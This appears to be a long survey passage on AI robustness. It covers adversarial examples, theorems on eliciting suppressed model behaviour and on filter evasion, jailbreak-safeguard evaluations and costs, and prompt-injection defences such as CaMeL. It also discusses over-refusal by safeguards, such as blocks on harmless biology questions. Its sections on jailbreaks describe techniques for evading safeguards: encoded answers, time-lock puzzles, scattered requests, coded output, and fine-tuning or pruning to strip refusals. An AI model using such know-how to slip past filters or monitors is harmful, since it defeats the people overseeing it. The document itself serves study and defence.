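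Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images affects how easily a classifier is fooled more than the number of pixels does. They enlarged handwritten digits to 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph has. Classifiers for the photographs were still much easier to fool than those for the digits, with or without adversarial training. The team called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

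Later papers apply the same kind of geometry to other cases. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) recounts a result for strings of n random bits, where an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by changing on the order of √n bits. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the argument to image networks with random weights. Networks have random weights before training, so this result is poor evidence about networks trained to resist attacks.

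### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Adversarial training makes models somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data no training method can avoid this. They invented a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong clue, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak clues, which are mostly noise but very slightly correlated with the label.

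Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of them all has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak clues. An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can move their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier will then be wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack can't turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that clue is still right 95% of the time under attack.

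No cleverer combination of clues avoids the problem. After the attack, an input whose strong clue is right looks exactly like an ordinary input whose strong clue is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong. Inputs with a correct strong clue are 19 times as common (95% against 5%), and this ratio sets the limit:

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × ordinary error rate

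A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacks in this example are not proper adversarial examples. If the strong clue was already wrong, the attack leaves every clue pointing to the other label, so the answer counted as wrong is the sensible one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues gave a more general reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The two classes overlap in the task that Tsipras's team invented. Yang's team checked whether the classes in four real image collections also overlap, using L-infinity distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

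| Images | Usual budget in the study | Gap needed (twice the budget) | Smallest gap between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The team left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, and for the rest the gap was always more than large enough. Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least twice the attacker's budget apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving each picture the label of the nearest class. An attacker who can cover less than half the gap can't move a picture of a cat closer to the dog pictures than to the other cat pictures.

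This proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't provide one. Finding the "nearest class" means measuring the distance to all possible cat pictures, for example, and a designer has only a sample of them. The gaps between classes were also measured on samples, so the true gaps could be smaller. In the Livermore study, attacks turned some pictures into pictures of something else. A classifier that satisfied the theorem would have to keep the old labels for those pictures, and most people would disagree with those labels.

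Even so, the reply seems to refute the claim that the trade-off is inevitable. Yang and colleagues also showed that changes to training can improve both kinds of accuracy together. They trained a network on house numbers with TRADES and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, at 0.9 and 2.4 points.

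### The data and parameters that robustness needs

If a robust classifier exists, finding it may still take much more data than finding an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label. They set the overlap so that a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with an error rate of 1% or less. The number of examples needed to resist an L-infinity attack of fixed size grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. At that rate, moving from CIFAR-10 images to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would multiply the number needed by about seven.

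The one-example classifier uses the example as its weights, and these weights are mostly noise. The noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it, as in the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. Averaging many examples removes the noise from the weights. Schmidt's team also proved that no other learning method could produce a classifier that resists attack from substantially fewer examples.

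The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every pixel is either fully black or fully white, the classifier can first round each one. This erases small changes, so one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why defences did so well on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white.

Two replies address what kind of data is needed and how much it helps. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, pointed out that robust learning partly means giving the same answer before and after a small change, which a network can practise on unlabelled pictures. With enough of these pictures, robust learning in the same two-cloud setting needs almost no more labelled data than ordinary learning. Less encouragingly, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved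 for simple models that extra data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard classifiers before narrowing it.

Practical experience fits the idea that a shortage of training data is a large part of the problem. The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt's team trained in 2018 resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. Adding synthetic images to the training data later improved robustness, which also fits this idea. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

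Robustness may need larger networks too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. They proved that its Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify a change to its input, is at least roughly

√(n × d ÷ p)

Fitting the data takes only about n parameters, but the constant is then around √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Lowering the constant to around 1 takes about n × d parameters, or 3,072 times as many.

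The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs, so any one such function is extremely unlikely to match a long list of noisy labels. For n labels, d dimensions and a Lipschitz constant of L, the probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Only a huge collection of functions is likely to include one that matches, and the number of distinct functions a network can represent grows with its number of parameters.

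Bubeck and Sellke estimated, with many caveats, that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The largest Lipschitz network in the last section had two billion, so it doesn't test the estimate. The law gives only a minimum size, so a large network can still be fragile.

The limit may not apply if either of two assumptions fails. The first is that the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a designer can stop training before it does. The second is that the data is spread out in much the same way as in the sphere example. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this second assumption, and the limit falls to √(n ÷ p), so about n parameters may be enough for some data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several extensions of the law, including one to the kinds of loss that classifiers normally use.

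### Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour

Developers usually train language models to make bad behaviour rare. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour that remains possible, however rare, there is a prompt that brings it out.

They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad writer starts with a small weight, α. As the model processes a prompt, it shifts weight towards whichever writer was more likely to have produced that text. Each sentence typical of the bad writer multiplies that writer's odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two writers are.

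If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds are still 2 to 1 against the bad writer after four sentences, but about 70 to 1 in favour after five. If training made the bad writer another billion times rarer, the attacker would need only about four more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

Other common measures lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without removing the problem. A fixed instruction to behave well adds a length proportional to its own. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds a length proportional only to the logarithm of n.

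Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on "agreeableness" in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They calculated that about three sentences would reverse this behaviour, and the real number was similar. They couldn't extract a bad writer from inside the model, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used that instead. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that real models are mixtures of this kind.

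The theorem also relies on scoring behaviour one sentence at a time. It concerns whether a model will behave badly, and a model that does may still answer a difficult technical question wrongly. It doesn't cover a behaviour the developer has removed completely, a strict limit on prompt length, or controls that act on the model's internal signals while it runs.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026) presents a proof about the conflict between safety and usefulness. It treats inputs as points in a continuous space and assumes that the model's response is an analytic function, a very smooth kind of function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere else. A model that exactly matches an ideal on a region of harmful inputs must therefore follow the same ideal on harmless ones, so it can't exactly match a different ideal there. But a smooth function can come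 extremely close to two different targets in two separate regions, which would be good enough for a developer.

### Filters on what a model reads and writes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *LLM Censorship* why no such filter can be perfect.

One limit comes from Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that had to identify every malicious one would face an undecidable problem. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically cover real ones. Virus scanners face the same limit,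 and people still find them worth using.

Their other argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a reversible code that the filter has no access to. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer, and must stop forbidden content in every possible code, has to block everything or allow everything.

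This assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Models make mistakes when applying codes, though they are more reliable with tools that run programs. Real filters can also read the conversation in which the user explains the code, or reject answers they can't interpret, and the proof doesn't cover filters that do either. But even a filter that judged every answer correctly could miss a user who requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them afterwards.

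Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine a more realistic weakness: filters usually use much less computation than the models they protect. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles. Such a puzzle is like a safe that anyone can close in a moment but that takes an hour to open, however many people help. Solving the best-known version requires a long chain of multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that there is no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the secret used to make the puzzle.

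A model with enough computing time can solve such a puzzle and read a harmful request hidden inside it, but a faster filter can't. The puzzle can also be hidden in text that the filter can't distinguish from ordinary prompts, provided that ordinary prompts are varied enough. Ball and colleagues used this to prove that, for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt.

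The proof covers only some models. The model it uses looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds inside. Ball's team calls this behaviour contrived, but argues that odd-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. This is a reason to distrust a filter around a model from an unknown source, but a weaker reason to distrust one from a developer who trains both the model and the filter and has no reason to train the model to behave this way.

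The team also proved a result about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies only to harm that nobody can easily recognise, such as a business plan with a subtle discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build.

The filters in these proofs all work from outside the model. A monitor that reads the model's internal signals could, in principle, examine them after the model has solved the puzzle. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball's team asks why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model.

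In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who also worked on the NIST taxonomy, reaches a broader conclusion by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails around AI systems. Under that theorem, any fixed set of rules for checking proofs leaves some true statements unprovable. As with Rice's theorem, developers can't use a limit on what any one checker can do in all cases to work out how often a particular checker will fail.

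### What the theorems leave open

The results for language models suggest that a defence cannot meet the guarantee standard when the user may type anything and the model may answer in any form. Nobody should expect to buy a general-purpose filter that provably stops every harmful request. The results for images mostly show that a defence needs more data or parameters, or makes the model less accurate. How much depends on facts about real pictures that nobody has established.

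These mathematical results are much less informative about the cost standard. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might exist everywhere and still be hard to compute. Nasr's team typically beat filters within a few dozen queries, so attacks on those filters were far from hard to compute, and the filters failed for more ordinary reasons than mathematical impossibility.

A developer can also get a guarantee by limiting what the model can say. If the school's tutoring chatbot could only choose hints from a list that a teacher had approved, no prompt could make it write out a finished answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe this option and note that it makes the model much less useful. For models that have to answer freely, they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by limiting who has access and monitoring what users do over time.

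## How well do safeguards on language models hold against jailbreaks?

Getting past the safeguards on the best-protected language models used to take an expert minutes and can now take many hours. But testers still find ways to do it, and some developers protect their models far less well than others.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model from behaving harmfully. Most of the evidence below concerns requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. We can infer little from those results about how easily a user can get a model to write, for example, an abusive message.

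### Why success is hard to define

Researchers can test an image classifier by counting its wrong labels. Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026) that jailbreak research has no such measure, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Even a very simple rule, that any prompt leading to harmful text is a successful attack, gives misleading results. It would count a request to repeat a dangerous passage that the user had pasted in, even though the user would learn nothing from the output.

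Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers to jailbreak prompts. Many of these judges count anything except a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the instructions are useless. People without expert knowledge aren't reliable judges either, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a developer filters a chatbot's answers with a model very similar to the judge. Both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the filter may get a nearly perfect score.

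Developers also update commercial models without announcing it while researchers are testing them, and a product may have several filters that outsiders can't examine separately. If an attack works in March and fails in April, a researcher can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem or the first result was luck.

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, 2026). Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is (SecurityBrief UK, 2026). A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle, though a developer grading jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in giving low grades.

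### The layers of protection

**Refusal training** teaches the model itself to turn down forbidden requests. The developer trains it on examples of such requests and rewards it for refusing. This requires no separate system, but the model may not refuse a request that looks very different from the training examples.

**Adversarial training** adds known jailbreaks to those examples. It is weaker for language models than for image models because the training program cannot efficiently find the worst possible prompt at each step. Some designers therefore attack the model's internal states, which are numbers that can change smoothly. The program shifts them to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate how much security either method provides, and that the designers of some defences overestimated it.

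**Classifiers** are separate models that screen what goes into the main model and what comes out. An output classifier can check an answer while the main model is still writing it, and cut it off partway through.

**Account monitoring** looks for patterns that might not be visible in a single conversation. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with detection of abuse after it happens, and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. If an attack takes thousands of failed attempts, the developer has many chances to notice it and close the account. Attackers are harder to spot when they use several accounts.

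Developers can also give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic set strict filters for the public without shutting out every security researcher, but the defence then also depends on how well applicants are vetted.

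### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to write many example conversations, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The team then trained two classifiers on these examples, one for inputs and one for outputs. To forbid something new, a developer can change the list and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks.

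Anthropic then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning one method that works on many forbidden questions. The test had ten questions, and in more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that got answers to most of them as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a more permissive version. Its classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by just over 23%. However, a test on a fixed set of prompts is much weaker evidence than the bounty, and the bounty had tested the prototype, which Anthropic couldn't sensibly release.

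A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless-looking material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to an output classifier that couldn't see the question. The team addressed these weaknesses with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

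That increased the computation the system needed, so the team added a faster first check called a linear probe, which multiplies the main model's internal signals by learned weights and adds up the results. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations for each fragment of text, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The system sends only conversations with suspicious probe scores to the classifier, then combines the two scores.

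The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. The probe may also avoid the time-lock puzzle problem that affects fast outside filters, because it reads the main model's internal signals.

The table compares four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. Computing use is shown relative to the first design.

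| Design | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest gain is in computing efficiency. If the first design needed about as much extra computing as Sharma's team reported (23%), the last one needs less than 1%.

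The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found eight serious jailbreaks across the three newer designs, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate, so the improvement is probably real. They found only one in the last design, compared with about four expected at that rate, but this difference could easily be luck. The team also changed the questions, the payments and the protected model between some of the tests.

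Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, and Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions. They also cite the 2025 definition, which requires success on only a majority of questions. The one serious jailbreak got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would seem to count as universal under that definition.

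Some attackers outside the bounty were stronger than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these experts did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Who gets refused by mistake?

The last design refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been real attacks, so the share of wrongly refused requests could be lower. The new design accounts for only a small part of the drop from 0.38% in 2025, since the team's rebuilt version of the old design refused just 0.073%.

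The average refusal rate across all traffic is also a poor guide to how often a biologist will be refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so a filter could block a large share of legitimate biology questions and still refuse very few requests overall. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

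In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If a developer can remove that many blocks and still consider the product safe, many people must have been refused unnecessarily.

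OpenAI has made a similar trade-off. It estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. It lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. That seems a sensible compromise, because a user who is mistakenly refused can still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

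### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests leading models, often before release and with the developers' cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. It also found that for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

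Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave the underlying times in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*. Universal jailbreaks had gone from taking 10 minutes to taking 7 hours (Davies, 2025). He compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information, so a single offensive reply wouldn't count.

Safeguards hold better on some subjects than on others. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. This suggests that developers have concentrated their safeguards on the most dangerous subjects.

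More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. Across the models in Davies's comparison, capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. If that is right, developers can't expect a more capable model to resist jailbreaks better without that work.

The 40-fold figure compares two particular models, so it isn't a general rate of progress. It also depends on the testers' skill, but the increase is hard to attribute to that, because these testers were gaining experience during the period, which should have made the later model quicker to break.

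Automation could reverse some of the progress in safeguards. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program can do much of the searching, the need for hours of expert effort is less of a barrier. Account monitoring becomes more important, since an automated search tends to need many attempts.

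### What developers report about their newest models

Developers usually report results from their own tests, and each chooses its own attacks. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods, so the figures mainly reflect the model's own refusals, which other safeguards back up.

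That cuts the failure rate from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement but would still be poor protection by itself. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

Tests in which the attacker can respond to refusals are more informative. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it released to ChatGPT users in October 2026. Both resisted attacks over several turns better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested, according to Bao Yilong's article for Wallstreetcn (2026). This comparison shows only that the newer models resist such attacks better than an older OpenAI model.

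Newer models aren't always more resistant to jailbreaks. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI found that resistance had worsened, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, praises the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

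Every version with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout. Someone who tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score while one of its layers was barely working. If an attacker had later found a way past the classifiers, there would have been little other protection. This is a good reason to give outside testers access to each layer separately.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2. That finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and how reassuring it is depends on how hard people looked. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers continued to block some harmless requests.

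Earlier that summer, a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic can fix a known vulnerability quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the fix would hold if an attacker changed the technique, which is how most of the broken defences described earlier failed.

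### What a jailbreak costs

Few tests compare rival companies' models under the same conditions. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, ran one in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks into components, built a program that recombined them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

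FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, reported differences of more than a hundredfold:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber alone |

The figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's program. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate of the cost of one search method, and a skilled person might spend less. Google has since released Gemini 4, which may be better protected than the model in the table.

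Expert time gives another rough estimate of the cost of a jailbreak. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 7 hours in Davies's talk would cost $700. The person who found the one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's last design took 30 hours, or $3,000. But all the testers together spent 1,736 hours, or about $174,000, and most of them found nothing. An attacker doesn't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds, so their expected cost is somewhere between $3,000 and $174,000.

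Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Someone who wants reliable technical help would get little from the second attack. The large difference between the two suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

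Needing this much effort would deter most casual users and perhaps many criminals, but if the jailbreak is then shared, only the first attacker has to make that effort. Detecting and fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore matters as much as making them hard to find.

None of these safeguards comes close to a guarantee, so in that sense the claim in Rando's title that the field is not making any progress is fair. But it is too pessimistic if safeguards are judged by how much effort a jailbreak takes. Raising that from minutes to hours is progress, even if researchers can't measure it as neatly as robustness to changes in an image.

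### Why open weights weaken the case

Most of the protection described here works only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers. The developer has no account to close and can't force anyone to install a corrected version. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The remaining safeguard is the training inside the model, and the attacker can change that too. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples, can remove its refusals. So can pruning, which deletes selected parts of the network. Attacking an image classifier this way would be pointless because it would only ruin the attacker's own copy, but a damaged language model is still useful to an attacker if it gives the dangerous information.

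Some researchers are trying to build models that resist changes to their weights. Rando and colleagues note that other teams have already broken many of these defences by combining changes to the model with changes to the prompt. Testing these defences is harder than testing image defences because a tester has to search over the model's weights as well as its inputs, and there are often about a thousand times as many weights as input values. Removing dangerous material from the training data also gives less protection against attackers who can change the weights, because further training can put some of it back.

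Weakly protected models also reduce the value of strong safeguards elsewhere, because an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok or download an open model. Expensive safeguards on one model then block only the help it could give beyond what the best easily broken model offers. If the two models are almost equally capable, the attacker loses very little by switching.

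## Can system design contain prompt injection?

System design can stop text planted in an email or web page from adding new actions to an agent's plan, but the text can still feed false information into an action the plan already includes. Agents with the strictest protection also complete far fewer tasks.

Unlike most jailbreaks, prompt injection usually causes harm through an action an agent takes, such as sending a file. Ordinary software can check that action before it happens.

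### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website asks visitors for their surname and pastes what they type into an SQL command that looks up orders. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname may get the database to list everyone's orders. As in prompt injection, the attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction.

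Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value for the blank. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank, since it receives its instructions and the email it is reading as one stream of text. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. In his view, detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Such defences did badly against adaptive attacks, which is consistent with his view.

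David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, and not to use one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

His argument is about the model, not the software around it. Parameterised queries send user input to the database separately from the command, so the database doesn't need to recognise malicious input. A developer can do something similar with an agent by locking in its plan before it reads any outside text.

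### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the budget file.

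1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the file to that address.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an email. Anything the program derives from the email gets the same label.
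5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks a rule that allows sending only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it blocks the action or asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to forward the payroll file to a stranger, an ordinary agent may follow it, because the model that reads the sentence also chooses the next action. CaMeL's planning model never receives the sentence, and the program it writes has no step that accesses the payroll file.

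An attacker who knows the design would target the address instead. The email might cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's, and the program would then try to send the budget file to the stranger. Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't send the file, because the address came from an email and isn't on the user's trusted list. The check doesn't use a language model, so the attacker can't get past it by changing the email's wording.

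### What the protection costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in published tests, but agents that use it complete fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's own design, it completed 59. Progent, another design that limits an agent's privileges, also allowed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but other tests also found a large drop in completed tasks.

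In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its rules switched on and off. Even with the rules off, CaMeL kept the planning and quarantined models separate, so neither row below shows an undefended agent. They also tested their own design, Randori.

| Design | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
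|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, rules on | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

The percentages are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks. But Garby and colleagues also cite a separate test in which CaMeL completed just 7 of 21 tasks on the messaging service Slack.

The rules are more useful than they seem on AgentDojo, where they blocked fewer than 1% of attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they don't adapt to the defense. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain, so separating the models is enough to stop it. An attacker who knew the design would target values that the plan does use, such as Bob's address, and only the rules help against that.

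Randori shows that strict rules don't have to have such large drawbacks. Its planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data before seeing any of it. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the plan can permit a payment based on that file. Randori also practises each plan in a simulated environment before carrying it out. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an advance approval. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

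### Do stronger models still need it?

Some recent models resist standard injections well without any such design. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, which take instructions from a coordinating agent. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with CaMeL's rules switched off.

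| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
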